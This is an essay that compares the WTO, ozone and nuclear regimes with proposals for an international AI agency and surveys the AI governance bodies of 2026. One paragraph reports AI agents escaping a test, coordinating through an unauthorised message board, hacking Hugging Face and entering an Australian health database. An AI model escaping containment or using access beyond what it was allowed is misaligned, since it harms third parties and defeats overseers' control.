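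The meeting in Yaoundé also ended a protection that many developing countries valued. WTO law lets a government complain about a policy that breaks no rule but deprives it of a benefit it expected from an agreement. For example, a country could challenge another's controls on drug prices this way. TRIPS suspended these complaints for five years from 1995, and ministers repeatedly renewed the suspension from 2001. Most members wanted to continue it, and only the United States and Switzerland had expressed reservations. But renewal needed consensus, and the suspension lapsed when members failed to agree, as The IPKat's *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* recounts.

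In the ozone regime, by contrast, the strawberry growers gradually lost their privilege because it expired unless renewed. A sunset clause favours whoever gains when a rule ends, and if renewal requires consensus, they need only one government to refuse. Founders of an AI body would therefore have to decide which rules should expire by default. If a safety limit lapsed unless every member renewed it, any government with a successful AI company could easily remove it.

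Most members could get around these vetoes by voting, which the WTO's founding agreement allows on many matters when consensus fails, but they hardly ever do. They broadly agree that consensus should stay. The veto may be a small country's only real power in an organisation where large economies dominate the bargaining. Outvoting a large economy may also achieve little, as with HFCs in the ozone talks.

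Some groups have therefore tried to make new rules without the whole membership. Sixty-seven members have concluded an agreement on electronic commerce, but adding it to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that some members objected to the agreement's legal standing, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). In the meantime, the 67 can apply the rules among themselves but can't bind other members.

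## Nuclear energy: the agency most often proposed as a model

Unlike the ozone treaty and the WTO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs inspectors who can enter a plant and check what its owners are doing. This helps explain why so many proposals for a single AI agency take it as their model. Governments created it about a decade after failing to agree on something much stronger.

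### The authority that would have owned the bomb

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch thought this would make cheating easy to recognise, because any dangerous plant outside the authority's control would itself be a warning. He also wanted the authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless activities as scientists learned more.

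Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto penalties. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic rules.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Governments would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each state would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. As the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

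Baruch and Gromyko argued most about the veto, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) considers it probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war. The order of the steps was a harder problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. If the plan had collapsed before that stage, the United States would have gained valuable information and given up little. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack.

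Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from this history, cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The vote of ten to none supports this. Without vetoes, the Soviet Union could have expected to lose most votes in the authority. The rule that stopped offenders from blocking their own punishment would therefore also have made the authority easier for the American side to steer. Because no outsider could lawfully do the same research, few people could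 have checked its work for mistakes.

### What governments created instead

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, the IAEA, and its founding statute took effect in July 1957. The statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The promise of help gave countries without a nuclear industry a reason to join, but it also means the agency checks an industry it encourages. An AI agency that both shared the technology and policed it would have the same conflict.

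All members meet once a year, but a 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency. Each outgoing board designates 13 members of the next one, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The board decides most questions by simple majority and the budget by two-thirds, and no member has a veto. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the arguments over these seats, quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that a board dominated by industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation". By the late 1960s the United States itself described the designated members as "de facto permanent".

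Members can change the statute if two-thirds of those voting approve and two-thirds of all members then formally accept. The change then binds all members, though a government that objects may leave. The first enlargement of the board took less than two years to come into force, and the second took about three. Members approved another in 1999, from 35 seats to 43, and it is still not in force. The IAEA (2025) reported that 68 members had accepted it by June 2025, out of the 120 needed, and that only four of those had accepted since its report to the 2023 conference. At that pace the enlargement would take about 25 more years, and new members can raise the threshold. Most governments haven't got round to accepting the change, so opponents don't have to vote against it.

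The agency's inspections, called *safeguards*, work much like a financial audit. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear material. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and declares where they are. Inspectors compare these accounts with the plants' own records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras to reveal any movement between visits. They carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, according to the IAEA (2025). The requirements are lightest for the states with the largest arsenals, because the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) choose which of their civilian sites to open.

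When inspectors find a breach, they tell the agency's director general, who informs the board. The board can demand a remedy, cut off the agency's assistance and report the country to the Security Council. Only the council can impose UN sanctions, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, and the council imposed sanctions later that year. The board had reported North Korea in 1993, but the council did not impose broad sanctions until after the country tested a bomb in 2006.

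### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. They were checking whether Iraq's declaration was accurate, but not whether it was complete. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at sites it had not declared and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. They discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to let them in. A defector and American intelligence helped them work out where to look.

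The agency already had the formal power to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. The board confirmed this power in 1992, but North Korea refused such a request the next year. In May 1997 the board approved a stronger remedy, the model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples to check for traces of secret work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the aim as providing assurance about "possible undeclared activities" as well as declared ones.

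The protocol binds only the countries that accept it. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, or 73%, had both the basic safeguards agreement and the protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither. Brazil, which has its own enrichment plant, opposes making the protocol a universal standard, Hiroshima for Peace reports. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily but stopped in February 2021, after the United States left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. So the agency lacks the wider access in some of the countries where it would be most useful.

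A smaller repair has also been slow to take effect. Countries with very little nuclear material could sign a short protocol that exempted them from most inspections. In 2005 the board judged the original text a weakness and replaced it, but 15 countries were still using the old version in 2024, according to the IAEA. Neither repair bound every country automatically, as an adjustment to the ozone treaty does. The nuclear regime took six years after the discovery in Iraq to write a better inspection rule, and 27 years after that, more than a quarter of the states it was meant for had not brought it into force.

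### The decision to make the treaty permanent

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they receive help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. During negotiations, several states without weapons did not want to bind themselves forever. The treaty therefore provided for a conference 25 years after it took effect in 1970, where a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty would have ended after a single short extension, while a series of periods would have given members regular occasions to ask what the nuclear powers had done.

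In May 1995, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote, since a majority clearly supported this. In return, the nuclear powers accepted political commitments on disarmament, including a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and stronger reviews every five years. Members also called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The decision gave later members stability. A government can more safely forgo nuclear weapons if it expects its neighbours to remain bound too, and it doesn't have to prepare for the treaty to lapse on a known date. But the states without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to make renewal conditional on disarmament. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has not taken effect because some of the required countries have not ratified it, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. The number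 of warheads has fallen greatly since 1995, mainly through cuts by the United States and Russia, but the last treaty limiting those two arsenals has expired.

It's unclear how much the lost bargaining power would have helped states without nuclear weapons. To use it, they would have had to threaten a treaty that also protected them from each other, and the nuclear powers might not have believed them.

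Members cannot easily revisit the bargain. An amendment to the NPT needs the support of a majority of members, including all five nuclear powers and every member on the IAEA's board at the time, so any of these countries can block it. An approved amendment binds only the members that ratify it. The founders left governments to decide in 1995 how long the treaty would last, and those governments set no later date for deciding again.

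The five-yearly reviews were meant to provide some of the pressure that renewal dates would have. They work by consensus, and the conference in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), three in a row had never ended that way before. The United States insisted that the final text say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its facilities.

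*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the nuclear powers cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, though they disagreed about much else. The failed text would have started formal discussions of those countries' reports on their arsenals. The treaty stays in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

### Inspectors shut out of Iran

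Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025 since then. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

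Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim for the attacker's actions, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, though it also said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. The Soviet Union had a similar reason for caution in 1946, since inspections could have helped an enemy plan a preventive strike.

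The agency has said repeatedly and exactly what it needs to see. A majority of its board can condemn Iran's refusal but cannot force Iran to let inspectors in. All four governments demanding access had either bombed the sites or supported sanctions against Iran. Whatever the merits of their case, their involvement makes it harder for the agency to look impartial.

### The bodies around the agency

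The IAEA is the central nuclear inspector, but it shares the wider work with several other bodies. The NPT is a separate treaty with its own conferences. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting governments agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. Euratom inspects civilian nuclear material in the European Union, and Argentina and Brazil check each other through a joint agency. The IAEA carries out its own checks alongside both sets of inspectors. The organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors that detects explosions, even though the treaty is not in force.

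These bodies can sometimes give countries a reason to accept rules that the IAEA cannot require. Australia, for example, sells uranium only to countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, and in 2011 the suppliers' group made the protocol a normal condition for sales of enrichment technology. The group also allowed a regional inspection system in place of the protocol, which suited Argentina and Brazil.

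The outside bodies can weaken rules too. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers' group to exempt India from the group's ban on nuclear sales to countries without full safeguards. India had never joined the NPT and had nuclear weapons, but it was a useful partner and a large potential market. A few governments were reluctant and could have blocked the exemption, since the group decides by consensus, but they gave way under American pressure.

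In Keohane and Victor's terms, the nuclear arrangement is closer to a nested regime than to a loose regime complex, because the other bodies rely heavily on the IAEA's inspections. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA alone would lack the export controls, regional inspectors and independent sensors that help the IAEA work.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear energy, AI has civilian and military uses that depend on much of the same equipment. Few countries can produce the enriched uranium that nuclear energy needs or the most advanced chips that AI needs. A country that leads in AI also has the same reason the United States had in 1946 to demand information from its rivals before it gives anything up, and its rivals have the same reason to refuse.

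The comparison is weakest on detection. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a few particles of dust may reveal that somebody enriched it months earlier. A trained AI model is a computer file, and copying it removes nothing from the original site, so an IAEA-style audit would not find the copy. Inspectors could count chips and search for large data centres, but if they visited only the declared ones they would miss any secret ones, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Even at a declared site, they would need access to the software to learn what the chips were doing, and that could expose corporate or military secrets.

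The American government controlled its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over, but private companies build most of the leading AI models. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major part of the economy, whereas nobody knew in the 1940s what atomic energy would be worth commercially. An AI agency would have to restrict valuable businesses while relying on their staff for much of its technical knowledge, which would give those companies more ways to influence it.

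Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, additional weapons are worth much less to it. They see no such point for AI, and without one it is harder for rivals to agree on a limit that both consider sufficient.

Bomb makers still need enriched uranium or plutonium, as they did in 1945, so inspection rules written decades ago still cover the right materials. AI developers, by contrast, keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a limit on computing power can become too loose even if everyone obeys it. An AI agency would need to rewrite its inspection rules faster than the IAEA did after Iraq, which took six years.

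## Proposals for a single international AI agency

The idea of an international AI agency predates the calls to model one on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation in 2018, when, by their account, almost nobody was discussing what institutions AI would need. They explained their reasoning more fully in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020). They wanted the organisation to start as an informal forum that issued non-binding recommendations and standards, because governments did not yet understand AI well enough to write lasting rules and would not hand over decisions that affected their security. If governments came to agree on more, they could add binding rules later, much as the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew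 into the WTO.

By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith were less sure that a new organisation was needed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had started work on AI. They thought adding another body would be counterproductive if one of these could take the lead.

Three of OpenAI's founders publicly called for an agency like the IAEA on 22 May 2023. By October, researchers had produced detailed designs for a body that would certify countries and for a single world laboratory. A draft treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development followed in 2025.

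### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that borrows from aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries apply them. The American aviation regulator also makes its own checks, and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short. The IAIO would likewise judge countries, not companies. It would not cover military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect agreement to come more slowly.

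To earn a certificate, a country might have to license every training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that carry out these runs, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would do this work, though a small country could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stricter version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a country that breaks a treaty usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. The stricter version would make punishment the default, since a government would have to change its law to avoid it.

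Trager and colleagues do not choose a voting rule. They mention weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus, and suggest reserving some board seats for whichever countries lead in AI at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They are also unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, because the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy.

One proposal leaves inspections of leading companies to each company's own government, because other governments might use them to steal secrets. It also calls industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern" and offers the Forest Stewardship Council as one model. The council certifies timber and gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and business members.

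These safeguards don't remove the problem. A government may go easy on a company it regards as a national champion, and the IAIO would see only how well the regulator seemed to work. The IAIO would also have to write its standards closely with AI companies, which know the technology best, just as refrigerant makers knew the most about HFC-23. Two of the proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which shows how much of the expertise is inside the industry, though it doesn't show that the design favours Microsoft.

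Later versions of the inspectorate leave more work to other institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. It would begin by testing frontier models, then develop the existing network of AI safety institutes and draw up safeguards through the AI summits. After that, it would monitor compliance and pilot data centre inspections. A separate agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would cover chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), an international council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the terms for selling advanced chips, and national export agencies would issue or refuse licences.

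### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose letting only one institution develop the most advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require cloud-computing companies to block them. They would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet, sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and promise not to do similar work elsewhere after leaving. The site would be in a neutral place such as Singapore. Any country could join and share the benefits, which Hausenloy and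 colleagues expect to begin with scientific and medical discoveries. But only selected researchers would see the most advanced work.

*Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, says it would replace a race between corporations with "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Yet Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would vote, how members could amend or leave the treaty, or whether it would expire. Their only safeguard against capture is a check for conflicts of interest when MAGIC selects researchers.

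Those gaps matter a great deal for an institution with a monopoly. If MAGIC's staff wrongly decided a model was safe, nobody outside could lawfully build a similar one to check, and anyone inside who published their doubts could go to prison. Baruch's atomic authority would have had the same weakness. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

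Two of the treaties that the proposal cites as precedents also did harm. It credits the ozone treaty with moving the world to "safer HFC technology", but HFCs warmed the climate. It credits TRIPS with helping developing countries to make medicines, but TRIPS made it harder for poor countries to get cheap copies of new drugs. A world laboratory could make mistakes of this size too, and the proposal doesn't specify who would correct them.

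More recently, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposed a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and limited to its allies, with a pilot project as its second phase. Allies could agree on this more easily than all countries could agree on a universal joint project, but it would exclude China and give it a strong reason to compete.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

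The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The institute believes nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban superintelligence until researchers do, possibly for decades.

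The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a hidden cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to break the ban by reaching 10²⁴ operations. It could pass the lower limit of 10²² in about a week. But better methods have been reducing the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, the same cluster starting two years later could match the result of the two-year run in under three months. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or its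 training more efficient, a ban that Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea".

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It would appoint a director-general to head a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the computing limits and the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus, without a vote by the other members, who could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

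Consensus makes it hard for a government under commercial pressure to weaken the limits, but it also lets any one government stop the others from tightening them. The council must also agree on each surprise inspection of a suspected site, so the treaty as written would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other, and the treaty promises whistleblowers asylum and legal protection.

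If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could act against it. Members would normally try sanctions first, but they could then sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker sat on the council, a finding against it would need its own consent. This would keep the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, but give it to two countries instead of five.

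The treaty has no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms might keep a small country in the treaty. But if the United States or China broke them, only the other could enforce them, and it would risk a war by doing so.

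The table compares the three designs.

| | Trager and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set standards for civilian AI and certify countries | Do all of the world's most advanced AI research | Prevent superintelligence until it can be safe |
| Members | All states, perhaps after a start with a few | All states, with limited access to the research | As many states as possible, led by the United States and China |
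| Voting | Several options, none chosen | Silent | Council decides by consensus; other members have no vote |
| Powers | Certify countries; members restrict trade with the rest | Monopoly on advanced AI; members ban large training runs elsewhere | Limit training and research; members may use force against violators |
| Changing the rules | Frequent updates to the standards | Computing limit falls over time; silent on amending the treaty | Council amends by consensus; 30-day emergency changes |
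| Leaving and end date | Warns that a key country's exit could lead others to leave | Silent on both | 12 months' notice and loss of large chip clusters; no end date |
| Guards against capture | Mixed board, limited terms for staff, home governments inspect companies | Conflict-of-interest checks on researchers | Mutual vetoes, separate American and Chinese checks, whistleblower protection |

### Why one agency might be needed

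The best case for a single agency starts with the AI race, in which a company or country that slows down loses ground to less careful rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained the rest of the world, they expect another country to catch up within a couple of years. A voluntary pause would therefore gain little time unless its members could make others comply.

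One careless developer can also harm people far away. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test, coordinated through a message board they weren't authorised to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia's AI rules could not have governed a test run in another country. These incidents were far less serious than the catastrophes that Scher and colleagues fear, but preventing them depended on the rules that applied to the least careful test.

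The other reason to pool resources is that experts are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Most governments can't hire enough of these people to check what companies tell them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a shared agency could do the checking for countries without their own experts.

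This argument applies to only part of AI policy. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, scores nine policy areas on whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can avoid regulation by moving to countries with laxer rules, whether some governments lack the skills to regulate, and whether national rules need to fit together. The benefits of international governance were strong for testing models, monitoring incidents, managing risks, overseeing companies that supply computing power and tracing where online content comes from, but lower or mixed for privacy, bias, the origin of training data and the distribution of chips.

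The result for chips poses a problem for MAGIC and the draft treaty, which both depend on controlling chips. But the paper is about what gives states reasons to cooperate in general. Someone who thinks a hidden data centre could end human civilisation will give chips far more weight.

### Objections and replies

A formal agency might take too long to create. Trager and colleagues reply that governments can start with a small group and add members later. They wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years after they published the plan, no body certifies countries as they proposed. Scher and colleagues propose moving in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration and exchanges of information, and reaching binding limits only in the third stage. This is more realistic, but the world would rely on looser arrangements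 for some time while AI companies kept improving their models.

The objection that a central agency would be brittle is harder to answer. All three designs set a threshold at 10²⁴ operations, though for Trager and colleagues it is only where licensing begins. If methods have kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit set in 2023 would by 2026 allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computing power in 2023. Supporters of a central agency reply that its experts could keep adjusting the threshold without renegotiating the treaty, as the ozone treaty's members do with their timetables. But the ozone treaty's members can vote when they fail to agree, whereas under the draft treaty either council member could block a lasting change.

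A new method might also need so little computing power that no limit on it would work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose a ban on research to prevent it. That ban would have to work in every university and company in the world, and people can do some of the research on ordinary computers.

An agency strong enough to stop a superpower from building dangerous AI could itself become dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise computing and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. That is a good reason to fear the race, but it doesn't show that an agency would be safe. The council in the draft treaty answers only to its own members, and it might be possible to slow the race through bodies that can check each other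 instead.

The leading states may also refuse to join. Trager and colleagues rely on trade to persuade them, but threatening to close markets works poorly against a country whose market and chips the others need. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger of extinction, but concede that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development.

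### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government became more openly opposed to central governance in 2026. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and said the country led China "by a lot". The next day France held the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

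China also leads a new AI organisation based in Shanghai, so its support for international governance goes beyond speeches. But it may still refuse to allow American inspectors in its data centres, as the draft treaty requires. A country that is behind also has more to gain from rules that slow the leader, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 when it proposed destroying all atomic bombs. The American and Chinese governments have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, which is much closer to the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan than to their treaty.

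Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke at the Security Council meeting. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. An agency like the one he called for in 2023 could do all this, but so could several separate bodies. Both men, whose companies had released new models in the week before the meeting, promised to slow down if they saw a threat.

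At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight. He wanted countries to agree on oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* reported that he wanted countries to use comparable tests and common terms and to learn from each other's serious incidents, but accepted that national approaches would differ. Governments could do this without creating a single agency.

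The UN will find it hard to meet that deadline. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped create the UN's two new AI bodies. He says in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that members can review those bodies only in 2027 or 2028. Governments can propose a resolution at any time, but Oweke thinks the UN will get a larger role only if the United States and its allies want that. He calls persuading them "an extremely uphill task".

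## The overlapping AI bodies of 2026

While researchers were designing a single AI agency, governments kept adding smaller bodies, including at least three between July and November 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly that September mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. The table shows the arrangements that matter most for advanced AI.

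| Arrangement | Started | Members | What it can do | How its rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Assess evidence and publish reports | General Assembly resolution |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN members | Hold discussions, which the co-chairs summarise | General Assembly resolution |
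| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | OECD members and other governments that endorse them | Recommend policies | Consensus of OECD members |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | Seven large rich democracies and the EU | Offer companies a voluntary code of conduct | Agreement among G7 governments |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 | States that ratify it, in Europe and elsewhere | Impose legal duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Every party must accept an amendment |
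| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Ten founders, including the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU | Compare testing methods and run joint tests | Agreement among the institutes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance | Under its founding agreement |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Two governments | Exchange views and warnings | Both governments must agree |
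| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Record voluntary promises on testing and alerts | Signatories would have to agree on a new text |

Most of these arrangements have little money or staff of their own. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, with help from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO. OECD members fund the OECD, which also collects companies' reports under the G7 code. Each government funds its own safety institute, so a budget cut in one country can weaken the whole network. China provides WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai.

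### What is binding

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes nearly every European state, wrote the convention with the clearest legal duties. The convention binds only the governments that ratify it, and takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It exempts national defence and lets each government decide how to apply the convention's principles to private companies. WAICO also rests on a treaty, but the aims China announced at the signing are broad. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists them as making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

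The convention has the most legal force of these arrangements, but it is also the hardest to correct, because any party can block an amendment by refusing to accept it. Companies and governments are free to ignore the voluntary texts, but these are easier to correct. OECD governments adopted their principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024 without asking any parliament to ratify the change.

The law with the most power over AI companies is the EU's AI Act, which the EU can change without any other country agreeing. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers any company that sells in the EU, so it has some of the reach of an international rule, though only Europeans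 elect the people who write it.

### The case for several bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the world should expect several institutions, each dealing with part of the problem. In *Global AI Governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called the existing set of overlapping institutions weak but thought strengthening it was the most realistic option. They doubted that governments competing over AI would hand real authority to a new central body, especially when existing international organisations work badly. They wanted to give those organisations more capacity and better links between them. The Brookings paper that calls consolidation premature makes a similar case for a network.

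These are mostly arguments about what governments will accept. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, goes further and argues that a distributed arrangement suits the problem better. Turbov's project at the University of Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the OECD and the African Union. The researchers found that the bodies had similar priorities, such as holding people accountable for automated decisions, protecting data and helping workers adapt, although they had expected divisions along geopolitical lines.

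The bodies pursue these priorities by different methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC emphasises having human officials approve AI-supported decisions in advance. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in the local culture. Turbov calls such rules *functionally equivalent* because he thinks each of them lets people examine and contest AI decisions. If he is right, governments could recognise each other's safeguards without agreeing on a single text, and work could continue in other institutions when politics blocked it in one.

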